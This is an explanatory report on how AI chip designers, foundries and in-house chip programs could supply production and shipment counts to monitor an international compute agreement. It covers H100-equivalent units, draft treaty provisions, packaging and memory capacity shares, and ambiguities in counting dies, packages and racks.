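# AI chip designers and in-house chip programs as sources of shipment and customer data under a compute agreement

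## AI chip designers and the idea of a compute agreement

An AI accelerator is a chip with circuits for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, chiefly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. A designer is the company that specifies such a chip, which a factory then makes for the designer or its customers. Most designers own no factory and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For leading accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan.

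Merchant designers, such as Nvidia and AMD, sell their accelerators to other companies. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta run in-house chip programs, which design accelerators mainly for their own data centers. An in-house program may rely on a custom-chip supplier, such as Broadcom, which turns the program's design into one a foundry can manufacture and may order and deliver the finished chips itself.

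A compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit or monitor the computing power used for AI. None exists, though researchers have drafted several. Any of them would need reporting points, meaning companies or facilities that must declare chip quantities or transfers to a monitoring body. Chip designers are candidates because there are few of them in the supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms: large AI projects need thousands of chips in power-hungry buildings, sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, computing power is simple to measure, and a few companies dominate key steps of production, including design.

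### One accelerator from design to data center

Nvidia's H100, which reached customers in 2022, is a useful example because later chips go through much the same steps. Nvidia's engineers specify the circuits, test them in simulation and send the foundry a finished layout. The records at this point are the layout files, the specification and the foundry contract. Nvidia already knows how fast the chip will be, but no chips have been made yet, so there are none to count.

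Nvidia then orders wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry prints many chips at once. TSMC prints the chips on a version of its five-nanometer process, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The factory logs how many wafers it processes for each customer. Some of the printed chips don't work, and the foundry and the designer both closely guard the yield, the share that do.

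Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two or three companies dominate this market, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organization. The memory companies' delivery notes can help an outsider count AI chips. Each H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, so the amount of HBM that goes into H100s limits how many there can be.

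A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, mounts the processor and memory on a common base and tests the result. This is the first stage at which a working accelerator exists, and it can be listed in a test log and identified by a serial number. Assembly firms put the package on a circuit board, and server builders install the boards, commonly eight to a machine. They keep parts lists and sales invoices.

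*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia's customers may deal with Nvidia itself, with a server maker such as Dell, HPE or Super Micro, or with a reseller that works alongside a distributor, since distributors seldom deal with the final customer themselves. So the first buyer, the company that Nvidia invoices, may be several sales away from the end user, the organization whose work runs on the chips. Each handover produces records, including contracts, bills of lading, internal transfer forms, shipping manifests, transport logs and the receiving facility's intake records. The same paper proposes that auditors follow a random sample of exported chips through all of these records, because following every chip across so many companies and jurisdictions would not be feasible.

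Finally, a data center operator installs the servers and enters them in its inventory. If the operator rents them out, the end user never appears in any shipping document. In-house chips take a shorter route, since a TPU that Google puts in its own data center produces wafer orders, memory deliveries and test logs like any other chip, but no customer invoice.

No one in this supply chain has complete data on it. The foundry can count wafers, the merchant designer can count finished units and name the first buyers, and the operator knows where the machines are.

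### Counting in H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. The usual solution is to count them in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's speed as a multiple of the H100's. The conversion normally uses peak speed with 8-bit numbers, a compact format that many AI models now run in. The H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a chip with twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

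Scher and colleagues write the unit into their treaty somewhat differently. They set it at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or at a "total processing performance" of 15,824. That second figure comes from a formula in US export rules:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

One multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so for the H100 the formula reduces to 989 × 16 = 15,824. Using the 8-bit speed gives practically the same answer, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The conventions give different results for a chip that is no faster with shorter numbers. If such a chip ran at 989 trillion operations a second in both formats, it would be one H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed and half of one by 8-bit speed.

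The unit is also approximate because peak speed is only part of what makes an accelerator useful. Real workloads run well below the peak, and many are slowed by memory. Scher and colleagues consider operations per second the most important measure, but their rule for which chip clusters to monitor includes a separate memory test so that a group of slow chips with a lot of memory cannot escape monitoring.

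### What an agreement would limit, and why it needs a count

An agreement could cap the amount of computation in a single training run, restrict what data centers do with their chips, limit the production of new chips, or only require states to tell each other what they have. The draft from Scher and colleagues would do nearly all of this. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require international approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

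Their calculations show why such limits depend on knowing where the chips are. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their peak speed, sixteen H100s would need 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the higher one. A thousand H100s would reach the higher threshold in under twelve days, and 100,000 in less than three hours. A state that hid a modest fraction of its chips could break the ban before anybody noticed.

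The question for the other parties is therefore how many accelerators might be missing. In principle they can find out by subtraction:

unaccounted-for chips = chips made − chips verifiably destroyed − chips that inspectors have located

Inspectors can supply the last term, but the first has to come from the supply chain, and designers' records are one possible source. If the world had made 20 million H100-equivalents, to take a round number, a one percent error in that total could hide 200,000 of them, twice as many as in the cluster that crosses the treaty's upper threshold in under three hours.

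Inspectors could find the largest data centers without chip records, because satellites and electricity data reveal them. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find too, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor tracking chips. They expect advances in distributed training to let separate data centers act as one, which would make a scattered set of small sites as worrying as a big one. They also think it is too easy to hide accelerators among ordinary computers. These are the researchers' own judgments and rest on no field trial, but both suggest that the smaller the clusters that matter, the more an agreement depends on production and sales records.

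Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the growing total, so a compute agreement would need records of past sales as well as counts of new chips. It would also need to establish who holds the chips. The same researchers think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a tenfold range that suggests how little people outside the trade know. Even a designer with perfect records would list the wrong holders for those chips, though its production total would include them all.

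### What the proposals ask of designers

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* gave later proposals much of their structure. It proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, that developers keep enough records to explain those snapshots to an inspector, and that a monitor watch the chip supply chain so that nobody could amass untracked hardware. Sastry and colleagues developed the supply-chain part into a proposed international registry, crediting Shavit and a 2023 study by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger that auditors could check, and each chip would carry a unique identifier.

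That scheme covers merchant designers on any reading, because they sell chips. Its coverage of in-house programs is less clear. If Google designs a chip, TSMC makes it and Google installs it, there may be no sale to report, and whether Google is a "producer" depends on how the rules define the word.

Later papers adapt the registry. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), it is the first phase of a longer plan, before random audits and security features on the chips. The paper describes the reporting companies as "fully capable of tracking and reporting these transfers". This is easy to believe of Nvidia, which already has the data because it invoices for its chips. It is more doubtful for a small reseller at the end of a long chain, where *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* finds tracing hardest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*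 (2025) asks chip manufacturers, fabrication plants (fabs) and semiconductor suppliers to report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory output logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase data from large cloud companies. But its detailed rule has manufacturers register their facilities, which suits TSMC better than Nvidia.

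Scher and Thiergart instead put the duty on chip owners and data center operators, who would declare in a registry what they hold and where, and update the entry when a chip changes hands. They rate starting the registry as highly feasible in under a year. To verify the entries, they want inspectors to check random samples of chips on site, and perhaps cameras. They would start tracking new chips at the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge ones. Designers would mainly help locate existing chips. Millions of relevant chips were already in circulation in 2024, with no central tracking that Scher and Thiergart knew of, but they note that many could be easier to find because few companies produce them.

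The 2025 draft treaty is the most specific of the proposals. Under Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of production plants so that new accelerators are "immediately tracked and monitored until they are installed" in declared clusters. The monitoring covers "production, sale, transfer, and installation". Monitoring of production "will start with fabrication", and the article also lists the making of memory and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop wherever monitoring is impossible. The two founding powers, the United States and China, could also cap the total number of accelerators made each year.

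Article VI does not name chip designers. Its duties fall on states, and its monitoring covers factories. Article V deals with chip holders. It requires each state to submit a register of its clusters, with chip types, quantities and serial numbers where available, to update the register at least every 90 days, and to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Article VIII covers chip design and would treat work on faster or more efficient accelerators as restricted research.

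In an appendix on finding existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose collecting the previous few years' sales records from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and from server makers. They rate this tracking as very useful for checking on other states, even for clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, reasoning that a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. The list does not include Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta. The treaty's definition of an AI chip includes TPUs, and a group of 32 recent ones is among its examples of a cluster that needs monitoring, so a state would have to declare Google's chips even though the appendix does not cover Google's records.

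There is a good argument for starting at the factory, because a plant is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can visit, while a designer can report its own output but cannot control what rivals order. However, a foundry does not know where a chip goes after the designer sells it, and Article VI provides for monitoring sales. A domestic law or an annex would have to cover the sellers.

The designers' location is another reason to collect data from them. TSMC's main plants are in Taiwan, whose political status makes it difficult to include in any treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections. Nvidia, AMD and the four companies with large in-house programs are all headquartered in the United States, so the US government could order them to report while that arrangement was still being negotiated.

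### Where diplomacy stands

No government negotiation appears to have taken up chip reporting. The nearest thing to a venue is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in September 2026. The White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue is meant to cover the technology's risks and benefits, and the two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

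Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on November 10. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, and to set up direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention declarations of chips or data centers. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

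Chips did come up between the United States and China, as a trade dispute. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes still open after the meeting. Three days before the meeting, Washington announced licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them in data centers there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That article, a reposted news story and so a weaker source, adds that chips were absent from both Trump's opening remarks and China's official summary. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Export licensing does make companies tell their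 own government about some sales, but that government imposes it alone and shares nothing with the other side.

Trump's stated position leaves little room for more. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on the day he met Xi, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

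Scher and colleagues outlined a gradual path to their treaty. The US and Chinese governments would begin with joint declarations and limited disclosure of chip data, then open secure channels between senior officials and exchange yearly confidential lists of data center locations and capacities. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed on an alert channel and on a principle about military decisions, but neither had publicly offered the other any figures on chips.

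## Why a designer can report output but not cap it

Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could cap the number of accelerators that factories turn out each year. It might seem simpler to put such a cap on the designers, since Nvidia alone uses more than half of the world's capacity for packaging accelerators. Nvidia could certainly report how many chips it had ordered and received. It probably could not hold down the world's total, for a reason that takes four steps:

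1. Most designers own no factories. They order from manufacturers that also serve their rivals.
2. The world's output of accelerators depends on manufacturing capacity for three inputs: processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging.
3. When one designer gives up some of that capacity, another can take it.
4. Therefore a limit on one designer does not limit the total.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about how the industry works today, and all of them have exceptions.

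### An example with 100 units

Suppose the world's packaging lines can handle 100 units of accelerators a year, and packaging is the scarcest input. The largest designer orders 60 units. Its rivals order 40 and would buy more if they could. An agreement then limits the largest designer to 40, which frees 20 units of packaging capacity. If the rivals take it all, they go from 40 units to 60, and the world still makes 100.

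The largest designer's report would accurately show its output falling by a third. Anyone who took the report as a measure of world production would record a cut of 20 units, even though world production had not fallen.

The rivals might not take all 20 units that the largest designer gives up. If they take half, the world makes 90 units, and if they take none, it makes 80. Total computing power can also change when the number of units stays the same. If each of the largest designer's units counts as 1 and the rivals' chips deliver 80 percent as much per unit, the total falls about 4 percent, from 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 92 before the limit to 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 88 after it. If the rivals' chips are 20 percent better instead, the total rises from 108 to 112.

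How a real limit would turn out depends on who uses the capacity now and who is waiting for more.

### Who uses the capacity

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, has estimated how much of each input Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025. It starts from estimates of how many chips each company sold or deployed, adjusts for unsold and unfinished chips where it can, and multiplies by the amount of each input that a chip needs. For packaging, the last step is:

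packaging wafers used = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of packages that work)

Epoch AI then divides the result by an estimate of world supply. Packaging here means CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the TSMC method that nearly all leading accelerators use.

| Input in 2025 | Nvidia | Google, AMD and Amazon | Others and unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| HBM, by value | 69% | 21% | 10% |
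| Processor wafers (3 to 5 nanometers) | 7% | 3% | 90% |

Google had about 13 percent of the packaging and AMD nearly 9, which leaves about 7 for Amazon. Google had 8 percent of the memory, AMD 7 and Amazon 6.

None of these figures comes from a designer's order book. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI estimated it for the months between analysts' year-end figures. In a separate calculation for 2025, which assumed a longer delay between making a processor and selling the finished chip, Epoch AI estimated that the four designers accounted for more than 90 percent of packaging and memory and about 12 percent of processor wafers. The bank JP Morgan counts 96,000 packaging wafers for Broadcom in 2025, while Epoch AI counts 81,000 for Google's TPUs, but JP Morgan's number may include chips for other Broadcom customers. The last column of the table is the least certain. According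 to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the estimates do not track Meta, Microsoft, Tesla or Huawei, so that column includes their chips, idle capacity and any error in the rest of the model.

Even so, the figures are good enough to apply the example to real companies. Nvidia's share of packaging is very close to 60 percent. If Nvidia had cut its use by a third, it would have freed about as much packaging as Google and Amazon used together. Google, AMD and Amazon would have had to raise their combined use by about 70 percent to absorb it. If Nvidia had made the same cut in memory, they would have had to more than double their combined memory use.

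That is a lot, but these companies have been growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Amazon went from 210,000 Trainium2 accelerators in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the fourth, or about 17 percent growth a quarter. If all three rivals expanded their packaging at that rate, they would take up the freed share in a little over nine months. This calculation is rough and assumes they could find the memory and the customers. It suggests that a limit on Nvidia alone might lower world output for most of a year before rivals made up the difference.

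### Capacity in the short run and the long run

The scarcest input changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the designers' share stayed between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. By then memory had run short. The designers took about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Some packaging capacity probably stood idle that winter because there was not enough memory to package.

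Processor wafers were easier to get, because AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and laptops. Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 than all four accelerator designers combined. Wafers became harder to get in 2026. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at around 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and have been near or above 100 percent since late 2025, partly because TSMC put off maintenance, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The three companies that make nearly all HBM had also sold their output through 2026.

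CNAS traces the shortage to investment decisions manufacturers made years earlier. TSMC and the big memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. In the short run, then, past investment by a few manufacturers limits accelerator output, and a designer's promises can't raise or lower that limit.

Over a longer period, designers do have some influence on output, in both directions. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, and for the lithography machines they need, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said he is nervous about whether AI demand is real and wants to be sure of it before he builds. So if Nvidia cut its orders deeply and permanently, and everyone believed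 it, TSMC might build fewer fabs, and world output would be lower several years later. But TSMC would also look at what Nvidia's rivals were ordering, so the effect would be weaker than Nvidia's share suggests.

### Whether rivals would take what one designer gave up

TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from both Nvidia and Broadcom, according to CNAS. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million chips to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough packaging. With this much unmet demand, other customers would have bought any capacity that one designer gave up in 2026. The evidence is indirect, since none of these accounts describes a large designer giving up capacity to a rival.

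The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, examines in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) whether making Nvidia's older H200 for Chinese customers takes capacity from chips for American ones. It distinguishes two kinds of competition between chips. Under "unit rivalry", two chips need the same part. The H200, Nvidia's newer B200 and Google's seventh-generation TPU all use the same eight-layer HBM stack, so a stack used in one is not available for the others. Under "capacity rivalry", two chips need different parts made largely on the same equipment. TSMC's advanced production lines share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, so it can convert a 4-nanometer line to make 3-nanometer chips.

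The difference affects how fast a rival could step in. Google could use memory stacks that Nvidia released almost unchanged, once the contracts allowed it. Converting a production line takes longer, because TSMC and the memory companies plan their output well in advance. IFP therefore expects competition for capacity to appear more under sustained demand than in a short production run.

Contracts also slow the transfer of capacity to rivals. Nvidia has reportedly reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output. In principle, it could pay for those slots and leave them empty, which would keep them from rivals and reduce the world's total chip output. But this would be very expensive and would work only until the reservations ran out or TSMC found a way to resell the slots.

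Some of the freed capacity could also go to products other than accelerators. Apple or Qualcomm could take the processor wafers, and the memory companies could go back to making ordinary memory, which was also scarce in 2026. In that case the world would make somewhat fewer accelerators. Packaging capacity is less likely to shift, because CoWoS has few uses outside AI. I expect accelerators to win most of the wafers and memory too, because AI companies have often outbid other buyers, but nobody has measured this.

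The computing power that the same inputs yield also depends on which chip they go into. IFP calculates that if the supply of HBM could not grow at all, making 100,000 H200s would delay about 75,000 B200s, because an H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight. The B200 is so much faster that the delayed chips would have 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s. A limit on only a designer's older products could therefore raise the world's total computing power, if the memory went into newer chips instead.

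IFP's analysis lists questions that US officials could ask a company that wants to export chips, and marks the ones the company could not answer. Nvidia can report its own orders, stocks and delivery times. It does not know what TSMC or the memory companies would do with freed capacity, because it does not see their other customers' orders. IFP recommends that officials ask the manufacturers those questions.

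### A limit on every designer

Now suppose the agreement binds all the designers and limits them to a combined 80 units. The packaging company still has 20 units of free capacity, but every customer that could use it for accelerators is at its limit, so world output falls to 80. As long as the agreement covers every such customer, limiting designers has the same effect as capping factories.

The cap would last until someone new placed an order. An AI company with no chip of its own could hire a custom-chip supplier, as a growing number already do, have a design ready in a few years and buy the 20 units. A designer in a country outside the agreement could buy them without that wait. The governments would also have to divide the 80 units among competing companies, each with reasons to ask for more.

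The obvious fix is to forbid foundries from making accelerators for anyone without an allowance. That would work, but the foundries would then enforce the cap, and the designers' allowances would divide it up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also puts the control at the factory, for the reason Scher and Thiergart gave, that few plants make advanced chips. Barnett thinks new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold, but that tracking would become much harder if production spread to more companies. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty, so his view is not independent support for the treaty.

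### Designers with factories of their own

A designer that owned its whole production line could cap its output without freeing capacity for anyone else. At the end of 2026, no large accelerator designer owns its whole line, though several companies come close in some respect.

Intel designs accelerators and runs advanced fabs, but it had TSMC make its Gaudi 3. Samsung matters mostly as a manufacturer. It runs a foundry and supplies roughly 20 percent of the world's HBM, so it could reduce other companies' accelerator output by making less memory. It would have the same power if it had never designed a processor.

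Huawei is the largest Chinese designer. US rules prevent TSMC from making its chips, so it depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry. But SMIC has other customers, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, would be an obvious candidate to use any capacity Huawei gave up. A limit on Huawei would cap China's production only if Beijing applied it to the other Chinese designers too. Chinese output is also small next to TSMC's. IFP estimates that a million H200s would have about four times the computing power of the AI chips China could make in 2026.

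The most ambitious plan is Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX that Elon Musk announced in March 2026. It would make processors and memory and package them in one building, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion 'TeraFab' chip project*. The companies have chosen a site in Grimes County, Texas, and SpaceX has told the county that it would invest $55 billion and possibly up to $119 billion. Intel joined in April, and Musk said in October that TSMC was in talks about a partnership, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

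Terafab aims to make a terawatt of chips a year, measured by the power they would draw. Musk estimates that the world now makes about 20 gigawatts a year, a fiftieth of that. He aims for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but told investors "I put big error bars on this", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). Until then, his companies will keep buying chips from TSMC, Samsung and Micron.

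If Terafab works, Tesla and SpaceX could decide how much it produces, and rivals could use its production lines only if the two companies sold them capacity. An agreement would then have to treat both companies as chip designers and manufacturers. There might also be no separate foundry whose records could confirm what they reported.

### Who gets chips first

Designers can also decide which customers to serve first when chips are scarce. Nvidia did this in March 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and made roughly 250,000 more, then stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. It moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had confirmed orders. Later that month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said H200 production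 would restart.

Nvidia had changed which chips it made and who would receive them, while total manufacturing capacity stayed the same. It did so within weeks because it already held the capacity. It has made a similar choice at gamers' expense, reportedly canceling its new gaming GPUs for 2026. IFP reports that Nvidia was also expected to cut production of some existing gaming GPUs by 30 to 40 percent to free memory for AI chips.

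TSMC makes the same kind of decision one step earlier in the supply chain. It has reserved capacity for Apple and other long-standing customers, even at lower prices, because it trusts their orders to last. So Nvidia can only allocate chips among its customers within the share of capacity TSMC has given it.

Governments could use allocation to support a compute agreement by requiring designers to sell only to declared data centers and put everyone else at the back of the queue. This would be most effective in a shortage. A company that Nvidia refused in 2026 would have had trouble finding a large supply elsewhere, because AMD, Google and Amazon depend on the same scarce inputs. In a market with spare capacity, it could buy from one of them. A limit on one designer's output would be least effective in a shortage, because rivals would then be most ready to take the inputs it gave up.

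Washington already uses allocation, for example by limiting H200 exports to China to half the volume shipped to US customers. But a designer chooses only the first buyer. It cannot stop that buyer from passing the chips on, and a customer at the back of the queue may still get its order later.

### Chips that need a license to run

A designer would have more control if its chips needed a license that the designer had to renew. Each chip would check its digitally signed license and slow down or stop when the license expired. The designer could then limit how many of its chips were in use, even years after selling them. It still could not limit its rivals' chips, so in the example the rivals could run their 60 units as before.

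Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways of building controls into AI hardware or the systems around it. He classed off-switches and remote disabling as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He based the ratings on work published up to April 2026 and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

Some of the parts needed to control chips through licenses already exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at manufacture, checks that its firmware is validly signed, and can send signed proof of its state to another computer. Intel has sold a service called Intel On Demand that unlocks features already built into its processors. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, described a scheme in which a GPU would drop to 1 percent of its performance when its license expired.

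The extra circuitry would be small. One design Ansari describes scatters thousands of security blocks across the chip, each able to shut off an essential circuit. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. It is much harder to make the blocks withstand a government that has the chip in its own laboratory and years to work on it.

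Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that chips containing them would take about four more years to become widespread enough. If the work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread enough roughly between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips without the circuits would keep working in the meantime.

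Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political. Whoever held the keys could shut down data centers in other countries, and he expects many states to find that unacceptable. Some researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but he found no detailed design for this.

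## What counts as a shipment, and how shipments are counted

Even a designer that cannot cap the world's output can report its own, and a monitoring body could add up the reports of several designers. The total would be meaningful only if every company counted the same object at the same stage, which they currently do not. Nvidia's chief executive once used "GPU" for three different things in a single speech, and companies announce chips they have made, sold, shipped, "landed" or deployed, often without defining the word.

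### Dies, packages, servers and racks

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a processor wafer, and a package is the finished accelerator, with one or more dies and their memory. A server holds several packages, and a rack is a cabinet of connected servers. Each Nvidia H100 package contains one processor die, so until recently counting dies and counting packages gave the same total. The next generation, Blackwell, began shipping in late 2024 and has two dies in each package.

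In a speech in Washington on October 28, 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had already shipped 6 million Blackwells, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). He said the previous generation, Hopper (the H100 and H200), had reached 4 million over its whole life. Both figures excluded China. He added that each Blackwell has "two GPUs in it in one large package", and Epoch AI found the same rule in small print on his slide. So the 6 million were dies, and Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages.

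Whether Blackwell had outsold Hopper depends on the unit counted. By Huang's count, Blackwell had already sold 50% more than Hopper, but it had sold 25% fewer packages. Each Blackwell package is much faster than a Hopper package, however.

In the same speech, Huang said Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs, counting each package as one, and also called the rack "one computer, one GPU". A company could therefore report one rack as 1, 72 or 144 GPUs.

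Other accounts of the speech missed these distinctions. According to the summary printed above the transcript, Nvidia expected to ship 6 million units in Blackwell's first five quarters, but Huang said it had already shipped them in about four. The headline of *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip* (Sun, 2025) reported another of his figures as 20 million Blackwell chips delivered. That figure included early sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and covered expected business through the end of 2026. It also counted dies, so it represented 10 million packages, most of which Nvidia had not yet shipped.

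Counts of Rubin GPUs also depend on whether "GPU" means a package or a die. Huang described one part of a Rubin rack as holding "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs", while the market research firm TrendForce (2025) counted each two-die package as one GPU. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had reported that Nvidia would name the first Rubin racks NVL144, for their 144 dies, even though they held 72 packages. When Nvidia announced in November 2026 that the racks had shipped, it called them NVL72.

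If inspectors took Huang's 6 million to mean packages rather than dies, they would look for 3 million accelerators that don't exist. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because if a designer reported packages and inspectors counted dies, half of the packages could be missing and the two totals would still agree.

The package is the best unit to count because it is the first working accelerator in the supply chain and its rated speed converts directly into H100-equivalents. Dies can still fail before packaging, and servers and racks vary in size. Package counts are also easy to compare with memory deliveries. Nvidia's video at the October 2025 event showed 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks going onto each packaging wafer, which makes 16 packages with eight stacks each. Three million packages would need 24 million stacks, which inspectors could check with the memory companies.

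### Five moments at which a chip could count

An agreement would also have to say when a package counts. A rule could require a report at any of five points.

| Event | What the report would count | Who has the record | Compared with deliveries in the same quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer out | Wafers or dies | Foundry | Higher while output grows; includes dies that later fail |
| Package finished | Tested accelerators | Packaging plant, designer | Higher while output grows; includes unsold stock |
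| Sale booked | Accelerators the designer has sold | Designer | Close, but may run ahead by the shipping time |
| Delivery | Accelerators that have arrived | Carrier, recipient | The same |
| Installation | Accelerators in working servers | Data center operator | Lower while output grows; leaves out chips still in boxes |

The gaps between these counts are large because output is growing quickly. If it grows at a steady rate, and no chips fail or stay unsold, the relation is simple:

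count at the earlier event = count at the later event × (1 + growth per quarter)^(quarters between them)

Nvidia's revenue grew 20 percent between its two most recent quarters. Suppose accelerator output grows at that rate every quarter, and wafers leave the foundry two quarters before the finished chips reach customers. In a quarter when customers receive 100 units, the foundry makes wafers for 144. By the end of that quarter, customers have received about 600 units in total, and the foundry has made wafers for about 864. The other 264 units are still in the supply chain. An inspector who compared foundry totals with data center inventories would find those 264 units unaccounted for, even if nobody had hidden any.

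Some chips never reach a customer, and others are held up for a long time, as Nvidia's H200s for China were in early 2026. Epoch AI records that Intel wrote off $361 million of inventory related to its Gaudi accelerators in mid-2025. AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter of that year over the MI308, an accelerator it had designed for China, after new US export controls. Such inventory can include finished accelerators that work as well as any others but that a count of sales would miss.

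Booked sales are a convenient way to count shipments because auditors already check them. Under US accounting rules, a company books revenue when control of the goods passes to the buyer, which can happen when they leave the seller or when they arrive, depending on the contract. But many chip packages go first to a server maker, which sells them again inside a server. A monitoring body that added both companies' sales would count those packages twice. Orders differ from sales because a customer can place one long before the chip exists.

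Installation is the event that matters most for what a state can do with its chips, and designers have the least information about it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Nvidia's largest cloud customers brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as with Blackwell. Smaller buyers may take longer, and chips can sit in boxes much longer still if the building lacks enough power.

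Independent counts have to combine chips counted at different stages, because the available evidence covers different stages. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are running. But its figures for AMD reflect chips made and sold, and for Amazon it had to decide whether "landed" meant delivered or operating.

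Companies' fiscal calendars add a smaller error. Nvidia's latest quarter ended on October 25, so Epoch AI converts Nvidia's figures to calendar quarters by assuming that sales run at a constant rate within each period. When sales are rising, this dates some chips too early. Reporting the date of each shipment would avoid this error.

### What the companies publish

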